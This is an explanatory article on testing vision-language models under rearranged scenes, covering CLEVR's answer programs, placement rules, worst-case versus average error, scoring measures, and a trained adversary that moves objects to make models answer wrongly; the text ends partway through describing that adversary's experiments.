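# How changes in object placement and scene layout affect vision-language models

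## What it means for a model to depend on how a scene is arranged

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Researchers often test such models with visual question answering (VQA), in which they ask a question about a picture and compare the model's reply with the correct answer. *Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) gives a simple example of how rearranging the picture should affect the reply. A box stands between two spheres, and the question is whether there is a box between two spheres. The answer is yes, and it remains yes if someone slides the box to another spot in the gap. If the model switches to "no", its first reply depended on something about the box's exact position that is irrelevant to the question.

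The layout of a scene is the positions and orientations of its objects, and therefore also which objects block the camera's view of others. A useful model has to depend on layout to some degree, because many questions are about where things are. This dependence is a problem when a change in layout changes the model's answer to a question whose correct answer stays the same.

### How CLEVR computes the right answer

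We can call the switch to "no" an error only if we know the correct answer after every move. A person usually has to look again to find the answer for a photograph, but a program can compute it for a generated scene. The classic source of such scenes is *CLEVR*, the dataset that Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) introduced.

Each CLEVR item starts from a scene graph, a structured list of objects with their attributes, their positions and the relations between them (left, right, in front, behind). The generator draws a random scene graph with three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. Blender, a 3D graphics program, turns the graph into a picture. The questions come from the same graph. Every question has an English wording and a small program built from functions such as filter, relate and count, and running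 the program on the scene graph returns the answer. "How many red things are left of the cylinder?" becomes

`count(filter_color(red, relate(left, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene())))))`

The program runs from the inside out. It takes all the objects, keeps the cylinders, checks that there is exactly one, collects everything to its left, keeps the red objects, and counts them. If the scene has two cylinders, `unique` raises an error and the generator discards the question as ill-posed. The full dataset has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, and nobody had to label any of them by hand.

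Johnson and colleagues also define the relation words. For "behind", they project the camera's viewing direction onto the ground, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that direction. They define "left" and the other relation words in the same way. These definitions are cruder than ordinary speech, as they concede, but they are unambiguous, so rerunning the program after moving an object gives the new correct answer.

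A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model depends on how a scene is arranged. One CLEVR question asks for the material of a purple cube that is in front of a yellow metal sphere. The picture has only one purple cube in its front half, so a model can answer correctly by ignoring the sphere and looking for a purple cube near the bottom of the image. When Johnson and colleagues set aside the questions that allow this shortcut, the strongest of their 2016 models (a convolutional and recurrent network with spatial attention) did significantly worse on questions about attributes. Rearranging the scene is a direct way to test for the shortcut. If the cube is moved to the back half and the sphere is placed even further back, the correct answer stays the same but the shortcut no longer works.

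### Three kinds of change

Take the counting question again, in a scene with one red cube to the left of the cylinder. Push the cube further left and the count stays at one, which makes the move an answer-preserving change. Carry the cube over to the cylinder's right and the count drops to zero, an answer-altering change. Or leave the cube alone and stand a tall screen in front of it. Now the picture no longer settles the question, and the right response is to say so. (The program would still return "one", because it reads the scene graph and not the picture. A test that removes evidence therefore needs a separate check on what the camera can see.)

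In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) had already distinguished photo edits that should preserve the answer (invariant) from those that should change it (covariant), although they erased objects instead of moving them. When they erased an object that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, a plain convolutional and recurrent model changed 17.9% of its answers, an attention-based model (SAAA) 7.9% and a modular one (SNMN) 6.5%. A fair number of those changes went from wrong to right, but these are equally a failure because the object should not have affected the answer. Some of the changes may be due to flaws left by the network that filled in the erased areas.

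On counting questions, Agarwal and colleagues erased one of the counted objects, so the count should fall by one. The same three models did not lower their answer by one in 78 to 81% of cases. This measure is harsh because it compares the new answer with the model's own earlier answer, and the models had counted only 39 to 50% of the original pictures correctly. A model that miscounts first and then counts correctly scores as inconsistent. Still, the gap between 7% and 80% is a good reason to run both tests, since a model that always replied "one" would look perfectly stable under answer-preserving moves.

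A mostly recent literature studies questions that an image lacks the evidence to answer. *VB* (2026) lists ordinary reasons why one photo may not settle a question: the relevant object is behind something, out of frame, too small or too dark. According to the survey in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), earlier studies removed visual evidence by editing or deleting parts of the input. A change of layout can remove it physically. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed an object between the camera and a target in generated indoor scenes, and treated the target as fully hidden when less than 5% of its pixels remained in view. "Cannot determine" is then the correct choice for questions about the target's size or position. The question of whether the target is visible can still be answered, so answerability depends on both the scene and the question.

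In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested eight VLMs from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, GPT and Gemini families. On unanswerable questions, accuracy ranged from 8.3% (InternVL3-8B) to 63.6% (GPT-4o), compared with 23.3% for random guessing. GPT-4o also had the lowest accuracy of the eight on answerable questions, 43.7%, so its lead seems to reflect general caution more than an ability to notice that something is missing.

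Vision-language models do not always decline to answer when they receive no image. *OneScene-Bench* (October 2026) reported that Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B-Instruct never explicitly declined in this condition. Gemma-4-31B did so far more often on spatial questions (293 of 300) than on counting questions (21 of 700).

### Average error and worst-case error

For answer-preserving changes it helps to have a name for the set of layouts that should make no difference. Write $s$ for a scene, $q$ for a question, $a(s,q)$ for the correct answer and $f(s,q)$ for the model's answer to a picture of $s$. Then

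$$V(s,q)=\{\,s' : s' \text{ has the same objects as } s,\ s' \text{ is a valid layout},\ a(s',q)=a(s,q)\,\}.$$

$V(s,q)$ is the set of all permitted rearrangements of the same objects that do not change the correct answer. Studies differ in which rearrangements they permit, with different rules on visibility, spacing and boundaries. In the box example, $V$ contains every permitted layout in which the box is still between the spheres, including those where the spheres have also moved.

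The model's average error on this question is the share of these layouts on which it answers wrongly:

$$\bar e(s,q)=\frac{1}{|V(s,q)|}\sum_{s'\in V(s,q)}\mathbf 1\big[f(s',q)\neq a(s,q)\big].$$

Its worst-case error replaces the average by a maximum:

$$e_{\max}(s,q)=\max_{s'\in V(s,q)}\mathbf 1\big[f(s',q)\neq a(s,q)\big].$$

For a single question, $e_{\max}$ is 1 if the model answers incorrectly for at least one layout in $V$, and 0 otherwise. The mean of $e_{\max}$ over a test set is the share of questions that the model gets wrong in at least one layout, and worst-case accuracy is one minus that share.

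A model's average error and worst-case error can differ by almost 100 percentage points. Mouselinos and colleagues let objects move on a 7 by 7 grid, which gives 49 positions per object and $49^3 = 117{,}649$ arrangements of three objects. If we generously assume that all of them are valid and keep the answer, and the model errs on exactly one, its average error is 0.00085% and its worst-case error is 100%. A tester who tried 5,000 of these layouts at random would miss the bad one about 96% of the time. With ten objects the grid has $49^{10}$ arrangements, and random testing covers almost none of them.

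In practice, an adversary can find layouts that cause errors even when random sampling rarely does. Mouselinos and colleagues trained an agent to shift objects so that several networks built for CLEVR would fail. They then took a small set of questions where this adversary had succeeded and tried up to 5,000 random valid scenes for each. They report that the accuracy of FiLM, a network from 2018, fell from 96.2% to 95.8% under random search and to 84.0% under the adversary. The accuracy of MDETR, from 2021, stayed at 99.7% under random search and fell to 93.7% under the adversary. If 5,000 independent draws from $V$ produce no error, the share of bad layouts is very probably below 0.06%, so the average error for most of these questions must have been tiny.

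But no study can compute the true maximum over a large $V$, so studies report the worst result among the layouts they tried. That result can get worse but not better as they try more layouts. *DynaMath* (2024) generated ten variants of each visual mathematics question and found that every model it tested scored significantly lower on its worst case than on average (the highest average was 64.8%, by Claude 3.5). Some drop follows from the definition, because a question counts toward the worst-case score only if the model gets all ten variants right. A worst-case score over ten variants therefore measures something different from one over a thousand.

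### Adversarial search and distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the scenes a model learned from and the scenes it is tested on. Adversarial search looks for valid scenes on which a given model fails, instead of drawing scenes at random. Either can occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both lower the score.

Object recognition models can fail even on images drawn from the same distribution as their training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million images of 3D objects, with camera and lighting settings drawn from fixed, uniform ranges, and trained classifiers on them. They then started from correctly classified images and searched nearby settings within the same ranges for ones that caused an error. Moving the camera produced an error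 in over 71% of cases, with an average change in camera position of 1.83%.

The classifiers were only 58 to 82% accurate on fresh images of the same objects, which makes the 71% figure somewhat less convincing. The companion experiment on toy data is stronger evidence. Its models separated two classes of points in 20, 100 or 500 dimensions with over 99% accuracy, yet the search still found an error near almost every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. Madan and colleagues argue that in many dimensions most points lie close to a boundary between classes, so a model that places the boundary slightly wrong leaves an error close to almost every point. The same may hold for layouts, since a CLEVR scene with ten objects has twenty position coordinates, but the study varied cameras and lights and did not move the objects.

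Mouselinos and colleagues found the opposite case when their adversary, without a check on the scene's boundaries, spread the objects so far apart that the view zoomed out and everything looked tiny. Models then began to call large cylinders small. These errors are real, but they occur because the images are unlike any the models were trained on, so the final test rejects such scenes.

An unfamiliar scene does not always reduce a model's accuracy. Johnson and colleagues trained models on scenes where cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four, and then swapped the palettes. The attention model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. Its accuracy on spheres, which had all eight colours throughout, stayed about the same, although the scenes around them now contained combinations absent from training. This experiment changed colour rather than layout,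 but with either kind of change, the effect depends on what the question is about.

The distinction is harder to apply to commercial VLMs. Outsiders generally cannot inspect the training images, so they cannot tell whether a given rearranged kitchen is typical of them. If a model fails on that kitchen, the cause may be a gap in its training data or a weakness on scenes the data covers well.

### Moving objects and changing pixels

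The best-known adversarial examples leave the objects in a picture where they are and change its pixels. The model classifies the original picture $x$ correctly but gets the altered picture $x'$ wrong, even though the change is too small for a person to notice. The size of the change is usually limited by $\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$, which caps the numerical distance between the two pictures. Sliding a box across a table breaks this limit because the pixels where the box was and the pixels where it is now can all change a great deal. A person can easily see that the box has moved and that the answer is still the same.

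Resistance to one sort of change does not bring resistance to the other. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated whole images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. With the worst combination on their grid for each image, the accuracy of a standard ImageNet classifier fell from 76% to 31%. Their experiments also showed that robustness to pixel changes does not imply robustness to rotations and shifts. (Turning a whole picture is milder than rearranging what is in it, since the objects keep their places relative to each other.)

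Pixel changes and layout changes also differ in who could make them. An attacker needs access to the image between the camera and the model to set exact pixel values, but anyone in the room can change the layout. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. In their best-known case, researchers had designed subtle markings that make a vision system misread a stop sign, but someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, and the wind sometimes blows signs over anyway. They also cite an earlier experiment in which moving an object around in the background occasionally made a detector miss or mislabel other objects.

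Gilmer and colleagues use the word "adversarial" only for inputs that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. A chair that a cleaner has pushed aside is therefore not an adversarial example, even if it causes a robot to misread the room. Mouselinos and colleagues raise a similar concern in their conference slides, using the example of a robot assistant told to pick up a sphere. Cleaners and gusts of wind do not search for layouts that cause errors, so the average error over the layouts they produce is a better measure of how often the model will fail. The worst case matters when an attacker can query the model and move the furniture to find a bad layout. At a large enough scale, rare bad layouts can matter even without an attacker. If one layout in 100,000 is bad, a fleet of robots that answers a million such questions a day would fail about ten times a day.

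## Keeping rearranged scenes unambiguous and scoring the answers

An error rate of one layout in 100,000 means little unless every layout counted has one clear correct answer. If a cube stands almost directly in front of a sphere, people will disagree about whether it is to the sphere's left, and a model whose answer differs from the key has not clearly made a mistake. Researchers therefore set rules for which rearrangements are valid. They also have to choose how to score thousands of replies, and different scoring methods can give very different results for the same replies.

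### The CLEVR placement rules

Mouselinos and colleagues reused the placement rules from the code that generated CLEVR. Positions on the floor run from −3 to +3 on each axis, and a rearranged scene has to meet four conditions:

- There are 3 to 10 objects.
- The centres of any two objects are at least 0.25 apart.
- Any two objects are at least 0.4 apart along the camera's left-right direction, and at least 0.4 apart along its front-back direction.
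- At least 200 pixels of each object are visible in the picture.

If the scene meets these conditions, a program reruns the question on the new scene graph. Mouselinos and colleagues discard the scene if the answer has changed.

Only the last two conditions exclude many scenes. Moving objects doesn't change how many there are. Taken literally, the 0.25 rule can never exclude anything further, because two objects that are 0.4 apart in both directions are at least 0.57 apart in a straight line. The 0.25 probably refers to the gap between the objects' surfaces, since Johnson and colleagues say that CLEVR objects never intersect.

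To see the rules at work, take the question "How many cubes are left of the red sphere?" Let x run from left to right and y from front to back, as the camera sees them. The sphere is at (0, 0), one cube is at (−2, 1) and a second cube is at (1, −1). Only the first cube is left of the sphere, so the answer is one. Now move the second cube:

| New position of the second cube | Program's answer | Verdict |
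|---|---|---|
| (2, −1.5) | one | Valid, and the answer stays the same |
| (−1, −1) | two | Clear, but the answer changes |
| (0.2, −1) | one | Too close to call (0.2 is less than the 0.4 margin) |
| Behind the sphere, with under 200 pixels visible | one | Fails the pixel rule |

The program returns "one" for the third position because it compares exact coordinates, and 0.2 is greater than 0. A person looking at the picture sees a cube roughly in front of the sphere and may reasonably count it either way, so the margin rule removes such cases. The second position suits a different experiment, which checks whether the model's answer rises to two when it should.

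The same move can leave one question valid and make another ambiguous. In the original scene, "What colour is the cube left of the red sphere?" has one answer. Moving the second cube to (−1, −1) puts two cubes left of the sphere, which makes the question ambiguous. Evaluators therefore have to check each question against each scene it is used with.

Rerunning the program also compares only the final answers. If both cubes move, the first to (2, 1) and the second to (−1, −1), the count is still one and the scene passes, even though a different cube is now on the left. A model that outputs "one" both times may have tracked the change correctly, or it may not have used the cubes' positions at all. Answer-preserving tests cannot distinguish these cases, which is another reason to pair them with tests where the answer changes.

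### How much of an object can disappear

Mouselinos and colleagues say the pixel rule keeps their scenes free of occlusion. But 200 pixels is a patch of about 14 by 14, so the rule allows considerable partial occlusion. Johnson and colleagues claim only that every object is at least partially visible.

The 2026 study of hidden objects by Zhang and colleagues uses a fraction instead of a fixed number of pixels. They render the scene twice from the same camera, once with the blocking object and once without it, and count the target's pixels in each picture:

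$$r_{\text{vis}}=\frac{\text{target pixels with the blocking object in place}}{\text{target pixels with the blocking object removed}}.$$

An object that covers 5,000 pixels in full view but has only 200 still visible passes the CLEVR rule. However, its visible fraction is 4%, below the 5% cutoff Zhang and colleagues use to treat a target as fully hidden. The same view could therefore be valid in one study and unanswerable in the other.

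Partly hidden objects may explain some of the errors that the CLEVR adversary caused, but they cannot explain all of them. Mouselinos and colleagues ran a CLEVR-trained object detector on scenes from before and after the adversary's changes and found no pair in which the number of objects or their attributes differed. One of the models they attacked reads the scene graph instead of a picture, so no object can hide another from it, but the adversary still lowered its accuracy.

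They also tested the scenes on people. Participants saw 20 questions, each with an original scene and a rearranged one, and judged whether the answer was the same for both. Half of the rearrangements kept the answer the same and had led a model to answer incorrectly. Participants recognised that the answer was unchanged in 91% of these cases, and that it had changed in 95% of the other half. The test is small, and a same-or-different judgement is easier to guess than the answer itself, but most of these scenes seem to have been clear to people.

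### Photographs without an answer program

A photograph has no scene graph unless people write one. For *CARETS*, Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022) used photographs with handmade scene graphs from GQA, an existing visual question-answering dataset. They filled question templates with objects and attributes from these graphs to build pairs of test items that differ in one respect. Most pairs differ in wording, but one of the six tests changes the photograph instead.

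That visual test starts from a question such as "Is there both a banana and a black camera in this photo?" The scene graph gives a box around the banana and another around the camera. Jimenez and colleagues blur everything outside the boxes at one of three strengths or replace it with a uniform colour. They also try cropping the photo to the smallest rectangle that contains the objects. None of these edits should change the answer. For a question about an absent object, they keep the boxes around one or two random objects, because no part of the photo should show the absent one.

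This reasoning depends on complete labels. Suppose the question is whether there is a knife, and the annotators overlooked one in the corner of the photo. The answer key then has "no" for both versions. If the crop removes the corner, a model that sees both versions correctly answers "yes" and then "no", and is scored as inconsistent. To reduce errors from bad labels, Jimenez and colleagues did not ask about the absence of unlabelled parts of labelled objects (a tyre, when the graph lists a car), and they excluded overlapping choices, such as "tan or beige". Such filters cannot detect objects that the annotators missed.

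They therefore had five workers answer each question in a sample, with "ambiguous" as an option. A question counted as a human error if most workers chose "ambiguous" or if no answer won a majority. On the visual pairs, people gave matching answers 89.0% of the time. The six models, which ranged from a basic convolutional and recurrent network to LXMERT and other systems from 2018 to 2020, gave matching answers on 78.6 to 83.8% of them. Since people's answers mismatched on 11% of the pairs, some of the edited photos or questions were probably unclear, which may also explain some of the models' 16 to 21% of mismatches.

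Blurring and cropping do not rearrange the objects in a scene. To move a cup in an existing photograph, someone has to redraw both the cup and the surface behind it, which carries the same risk of flaws as erasing objects, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

Zhang and colleagues computed the correct answers from the geometry of their computer-generated indoor scenes. Seven reviewers also inspected the pictures and removed about a third of the candidates. They could discard a question but not change its answer. The team kept a question about a partly hidden target only if reviewers could reliably recover the answer from what remained in view. This check is stricter than a pixel count, because 200 pixels of a cube's edge and 200 pixels of its blank side are not equally informative. It also makes the test easier than a random sample of partly hidden objects would be, because it removes the hardest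 views.

Some errors on real photographs can be proved without knowing the correct answer. One test used 35 pairs of similar household objects, each photographed from two viewpoints, one nearer to each object. For each picture separately, the model had to name the physically larger object. The objects do not change size when the camera moves, so if a model names a different object each time, at least one reply is wrong. In 2026, GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 30 of the 35 pairs and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 23. The true number of pairs with an error may be higher, because this method misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

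The same idea works for moved objects. If a tester moves a chair across a room and asks of both pictures whether it is taller than the table, the model's answer should stay the same, and no one needs to measure the chair or the table. The tester only has to be sure that the move doesn't change the correct answer and that both pictures show enough to determine it.

### Drops in accuracy and changed answers

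The most common score is the drop in accuracy after a rearrangement. If $X$ is the accuracy on the original scenes and $Y$ the accuracy on the rearranged ones, the absolute drop is $X-Y$, in percentage points, and the relative drop is $(X-Y)/X$.

Absolute and relative drops in accuracy can rank models differently. Under the CLEVR adversary, the accuracy of SAN, an attention network from 2016, fell 10.2 points, from 72.1% to 61.9%. FiLM lost more points (12.2) but a smaller share of its accuracy (12.7%, against 14.2% for SAN). Mouselinos and colleagues report the relative drop, which readers can mistake for percentage points.

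Neither version accounts for guessing. A model that falls from 60% to 50% on balanced yes/no questions is doing no better than chance, but its relative drop is only 17%. A fall from 100% to 90% is a relative drop of 10% and leaves the model well above chance.

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. If a rearrangement turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the drop in accuracy is zero, but the answer-change rate counts all twenty. This rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes after the scene is rearranged, whether or not either answer is correct.

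The names of these measures can mislead anyone comparing studies. Mouselinos and colleagues use "consistency" for the rate at which answers change, so a high value is bad. Jimenez and colleagues use "self-consistency" for the share of pairs on which the two replies fit together, so a high value is good. Mouselinos and colleagues also report the share of cases in which a correct answer changed, which they call "drop".

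### Scoring answers in pairs

Paired testing shows more about a model than average accuracy does, because it scores the two replies together. Let there be $K$ pairs, with correct answers $a_{i1}$ and $a_{i2}$ and model answers $\hat a_{i1}$ and $\hat a_{i2}$. Ordinary accuracy is the share of all $2K$ answers that are correct:

$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbf 1[\hat a_{i1}=a_{i1}]+\mathbf 1[\hat a_{i2}=a_{i2}]\Big).$$

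Paired accuracy, which Jimenez and colleagues call comprehensive accuracy, gives credit only when both answers are correct:

$$\text{PairAcc}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[\hat a_{i1}=a_{i1}\ \text{and}\ \hat a_{i2}=a_{i2}\big].$$

Self-consistency measures how often a model's two replies match on answer-preserving pairs and how often they differ on answer-altering pairs, whether or not the replies are correct.

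Two very poor strategies show what each score can and cannot detect. Suppose all questions are yes/no and the correct answers are half "yes" and half "no":

| Strategy | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes", answer-preserving pairs | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Always "yes", answer-altering pairs | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss, either kind of pair | 50% | 50% | 25% |

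Accuracy is the same in every row. A program that answers without using the picture has perfect self-consistency on answer-preserving pairs. A weaker form of this effect appears in the visual test, where LXMERT, the strongest of the six models overall, had the lowest self-consistency (78.6%), and the basic network had 80.0%.

The gap between the first two measures has a simple meaning. A pair with both answers right adds equally to accuracy and paired accuracy, and a pair with both wrong adds to neither. A pair with exactly one right adds half a pair to accuracy and nothing to paired accuracy. So

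$$\text{Acc}-\text{PairAcc}=\tfrac12\times(\text{share of pairs with exactly one right answer}).$$

In the visual test, paired accuracy was 4 to 8 points below accuracy, so the models got exactly one version of the photo right on roughly 8 to 16% of pairs. The gap was much larger when Jimenez and colleagues negated the question, for example by asking "Are there any apples in this picture?" and then "Are there no apples in this picture?" LXMERT's accuracy was 52.3% and its paired accuracy 17.0%, so it got exactly one of the two right on about 71% of pairs. On most of those it must have given the same reply to both questions. This tendency to repeat its answer put its paired accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing, although its accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give.

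They then retrained LXMERT with 95,000 extra questions that used the same templates as the test questions but different photos. Its paired accuracy on negation rose to 83.6%, while its accuracy on GQA's ordinary validation questions stayed at about 70.6%. The ordinary score therefore barely reflected a large change in the model's behaviour. The higher negation score may partly reflect familiarity with the templates.

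### Worst-case accuracy

Paired accuracy on answer-preserving pairs is worst-case accuracy over two layouts. With more layouts, worst-case accuracy depends heavily on how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose a model answers 10 questions in 5 valid layouts each and gets 5 of the 50 answers wrong. Its mean accuracy is 90% wherever the errors fall. If they fall on five different questions, only the other five are correct in every layout, so worst-case accuracy is 50%. If all five fall on one question, the other nine are correct in every layout, so worst-case accuracy is 90%.

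These results point to different faults. In the first case, the model can answer every question but gets half of them wrong when the objects are in certain places. In the second, it fails one question in every arrangement, so the cause is more likely to be an object, a word or the type of question. The mean alone does not distinguish these two cases. The worst-case score alone does not distinguish the first case from a model that fails five questions on every layout, because both score 50%, but that model's mean would also be 50%.

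More generally, if a model errs on a share $e$ of answers and each question has $k$ layouts, the share of questions with at least one error lies between $e$ and $ke$ (or 1, if $ke$ exceeds 1). If errors were independent, a model with $e=0.1$ would have a worst-case accuracy of about $0.9^5$, or 59%, with five layouts. The same model would have a worst-case accuracy of 35% with ten.

Some of these errors may have nothing to do with layout, because many VLMs pick their words partly at random and can give different replies to the same picture and question. To measure this effect, a tester can submit the unchanged picture five times and compute the worst-case accuracy over the five replies. If worst-case accuracy is lower still over five different layouts, the further drop is due to the layouts. Alternatively, the tester can minimize the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to 0, as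 Zhang and colleagues did when they tested whether extra evidence helped Gemini-2.5-Flash.

### Scores that follow the size of a change

A single score doesn't separate results for targets that are 90% visible from results for those that are 10% visible, so Zhang and colleagues also plotted the models' behaviour against the visible fraction, $r_{\text{vis}}$. A target that covers 4,000 pixels when unobstructed might show 3,000, 1,000 and 100 pixels in three successive pictures, which gives visible fractions of 75%, 25% and 2.5%. A good model would answer while the evidence is sufficient and switch to "cannot determine" as it becomes insufficient. A flat line means that the model's tendency to abstain depends little on how much of the target is visible, even if its average score is respectable.

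Testers can do the same with distance moved, the number of objects in the way, or how close a cube comes to the left-right margin. The order of the pictures matters less than measuring severity from the scene, independently of the model's replies. If testers called a view "severe" because models failed on it, the curve would slope downwards because of how they had defined severity.

Questions with a "cannot determine" option need two further scores. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model chooses that option. Precision is the share of its "cannot determine" replies that fall on unanswerable questions. In the occlusion test by Zhang and colleagues, 22% of questions were unanswerable, so a model that always declined would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 22%. GPT-4o had the highest recall of the eight models, but its precision was only 41.9%, so most of its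 refusals were on answerable questions. GPT-5-mini declined much less often, with a precision of 62.9%, but its recall of 8.4% means it missed most of the unanswerable questions.

### Controls

A human baseline shows how often careful viewers agree with the answer key. For CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues asked online workers 5,500 random test questions and took the majority answer from three workers for each. Mouselinos and colleagues cite the human accuracy as 92.6%, and most later CLEVR models score higher than that on the original scenes. Rearranged scenes may be harder for everyone, so people need to answer questions about those scenes too, ideally in the same format as the model.

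Testing a model without the image shows how much it can score from the question alone. Johnson and colleagues trained a recurrent network on CLEVR questions without pictures. It was right about 50% of the time on size and on material, 33.3% on shape and 12.5% on colour. Random guessing would give the same results, since there are two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours. The wording of these questions therefore reveals very little about the answers.

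A tester can check how much an existing VLM relies on the picture by leaving it out. Zhang and colleagues did this with Gemini-2.5-Flash on a sample of occlusion questions. Without the picture, its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 20.0% on answerable questions, but only from 56.0% to 49.3% on unanswerable ones. Declining to answer is sensible when the picture is missing, but since the model scored almost as well without it, a score of 56% on unanswerable questions is weak evidence that the model noticed an object was hidden.

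A constant-answer baseline is the score of a program that always gives the same answer. Johnson and colleagues used the most frequent training answer for each type of question, and on questions about attributes this baseline did no better than the network without pictures. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options in their multiple-choice test so that a constant answer, such as always choosing option C, gains nothing. They also asked Gemini-2.5-Flash 600 questions without options. Its accuracy on the occlusion questions barely changed (49.3% on answerable and 56.7% on unanswerable ones), so the multiple-choice format does not seem to have inflated those scores.

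A tester who shuffles the answer options separately for each layout of a question could easily blame the layout for errors caused by the new order. When Jimenez and colleagues swapped the order of terms in a question ("a van or a truck" for "a truck or a van"), LXMERT gave a different answer on 29% of pairs, compared with about 1% for people. It is safer to shuffle once per question and keep that order for all its layouts.

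Adversarial search also needs a control that tries random valid layouts with the same number of queries. If a share $p$ of valid layouts causes an error, the chance that $n$ random tries find at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.1\%$, this is 1% after 10 tries, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. In that case, a search that finds an error after 5,000 queries has shown little advantage over random placement.

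The random search by Mouselinos and colleagues had to follow the same validity rules as the adversary and could not add or remove objects or change the lights or camera. They chose questions on which the adversary had already succeeded, which favours the adversary because questions on which only random search would succeed had little chance of being included. Random search found so few errors that this bias is unlikely to have reversed the result. However, the adversary also queried the models throughout its training, and an equal budget has to include those queries.

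## A trained adversary that rearranges CLEVR scenes

By 2021, several neural networks had outscored people on CLEVR, and many researchers considered the dataset solved. Mouselinos and colleagues suspected that the models were succeeding in the same way as Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's unintentional cues. They tested this with a two-player game in which an adversary, a second neural network, learns to rearrange scenes so that the CLEVR model under test changes its answer.

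Mouselinos and colleagues point out in their slides that earlier attacks on vision systems usually needed information that outsiders lack. This includes the model's gradients, which describe how its output responds to small changes, and the probability it gives to each possible answer. The new adversary uses only the model's answers, so the game is a black-box test. However, the adversary also needs a scene graph, a question program and a renderer, which are readily available only for computer-generated scenes.

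The team tested seven models:

- SAN (2016) uses attention to pick out parts of the picture.
- RN (2017), a relation network, compares parts of the scene in pairs.
- FiLM (2018) uses the question to strengthen or weaken particular image features.
- IEP (2017) and TbD (2018) translate the question into a program and run it with small neural networks, one for each step.
- MDETR (2021) is a transformer that also detects objects in the picture.
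- The seventh model, which the team built, is a transformer that takes the scene graph as input instead of a picture.

The researchers downloaded trained copies of SAN, IEP, TbD and MDETR, and trained FiLM and RN themselves from published code. All seven models are specialists for CLEVR questions, not general-purpose VLMs of the kind people use in 2026.

### One round of the game

*Visual and Language Reasoning in Deep Learning Models* (Mouselinos, 2025), a doctoral thesis that retells the study, gives an example with TbD. Asked for the number of tiny matte cylinders, TbD answered "two" for the original scene and "one" after the adversary moved the objects. The question does not mention position, so moving the objects can't change the correct answer as long as the cylinders stay visible.

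A round has five steps:

1. The tested model answers the question about the original picture.
2. The adversary takes in the scene graph and the question. For each object it outputs two lists of seven probabilities, one for the left-right direction and one for the front-back direction.
3. A program draws one value from each list and moves the object accordingly, so each object has 49 possible moves.
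4. Two checks follow. The first applies the CLEVR placement rules, and the second reruns the question program to confirm that the correct answer is the same. If either check fails, the round ends here.
5. Blender renders the new scene, and the tested model answers the same question again.

The adversary uses a relation network to process the scene and question. Before the game, Mouselinos and colleagues trained this network to answer CLEVR questions from scene graphs, and it reached 97.6% accuracy. The adversary therefore starts with features that link a question to the objects it concerns, but it still has to learn which moves cause errors.

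It learns from a reward at the end of each round:

| Outcome of the round | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model's answer changes, and its first answer was correct | 1 |
| The model's answer changes, and its first answer was wrong | 0.1 |
| The model's answer stays the same | −0.1 |
| The layout is invalid | −0.8 |

The second row applies even if the new answer is correct, so the adversary earns a little for a move that helps the model.

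The large penalty for invalid layouts determines how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the model's first answer is correct. Let $v$ be the chance that a layout is valid, and $p$ the chance that a valid layout makes the model change its answer. The expected reward is

$$v\,[\,p-0.1(1-p)\,]-0.8(1-v).$$

A layout that is certain to be valid and harmless earns −0.1. The risky layout does better on average only if $v(0.7+1.1p)>0.7$. If half of its valid versions would cause an error ($p=0.5$), it must be valid more than 56% of the time. If only a tenth would ($p=0.1$), it must be valid more than 86% of the time. An adversary that scattered objects at random would probably receive many penalties, especially in crowded scenes.

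The training method is Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a standard form of reinforcement learning. One part of the adversary, the actor, produces the probabilities for the moves. Another part, the critic, predicts the reward $V$. After the round, training compares the actual reward $r$ with this prediction:

$$A=r-V,\qquad L_{\text{actor}}=-A\log\pi(\text{moves}),\qquad L_{\text{critic}}=(r-V)^2.$$

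Here $\pi(\text{moves})$ is the probability the actor assigned to the moves it made. If the critic predicted −0.3 and the tested model's answer then changed from correct to wrong, $A$ is 1.3, and training makes those moves more likely for similar inputs. If the layout was invalid instead, $A$ is −0.5, and training makes them less likely.

Each episode has only one step, in which the adversary proposes a complete rearrangement. It never moves an object, checks the answer and adjusts the object again within an episode. It improves only because the same questions come up many times during training.

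The adversary's reward does not favour small moves. The floor is six units wide and the grid has seven positions in each direction, so neighbouring positions are about one unit apart. Mouselinos and colleagues describe the changes as "surprisingly minimal", and the thesis mentions "tiny shifts in object positions", but these are impressions of example pictures.

### Ten, a hundred or a thousand questions

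Mouselinos and colleagues drew random sets of 10, 100 or 1,000 questions, which they call mini-games, and trained a separate adversary for each set, because training one on the whole of CLEVR would have taken too much computing time. They ran each mini-game thirty times from different random starting points.

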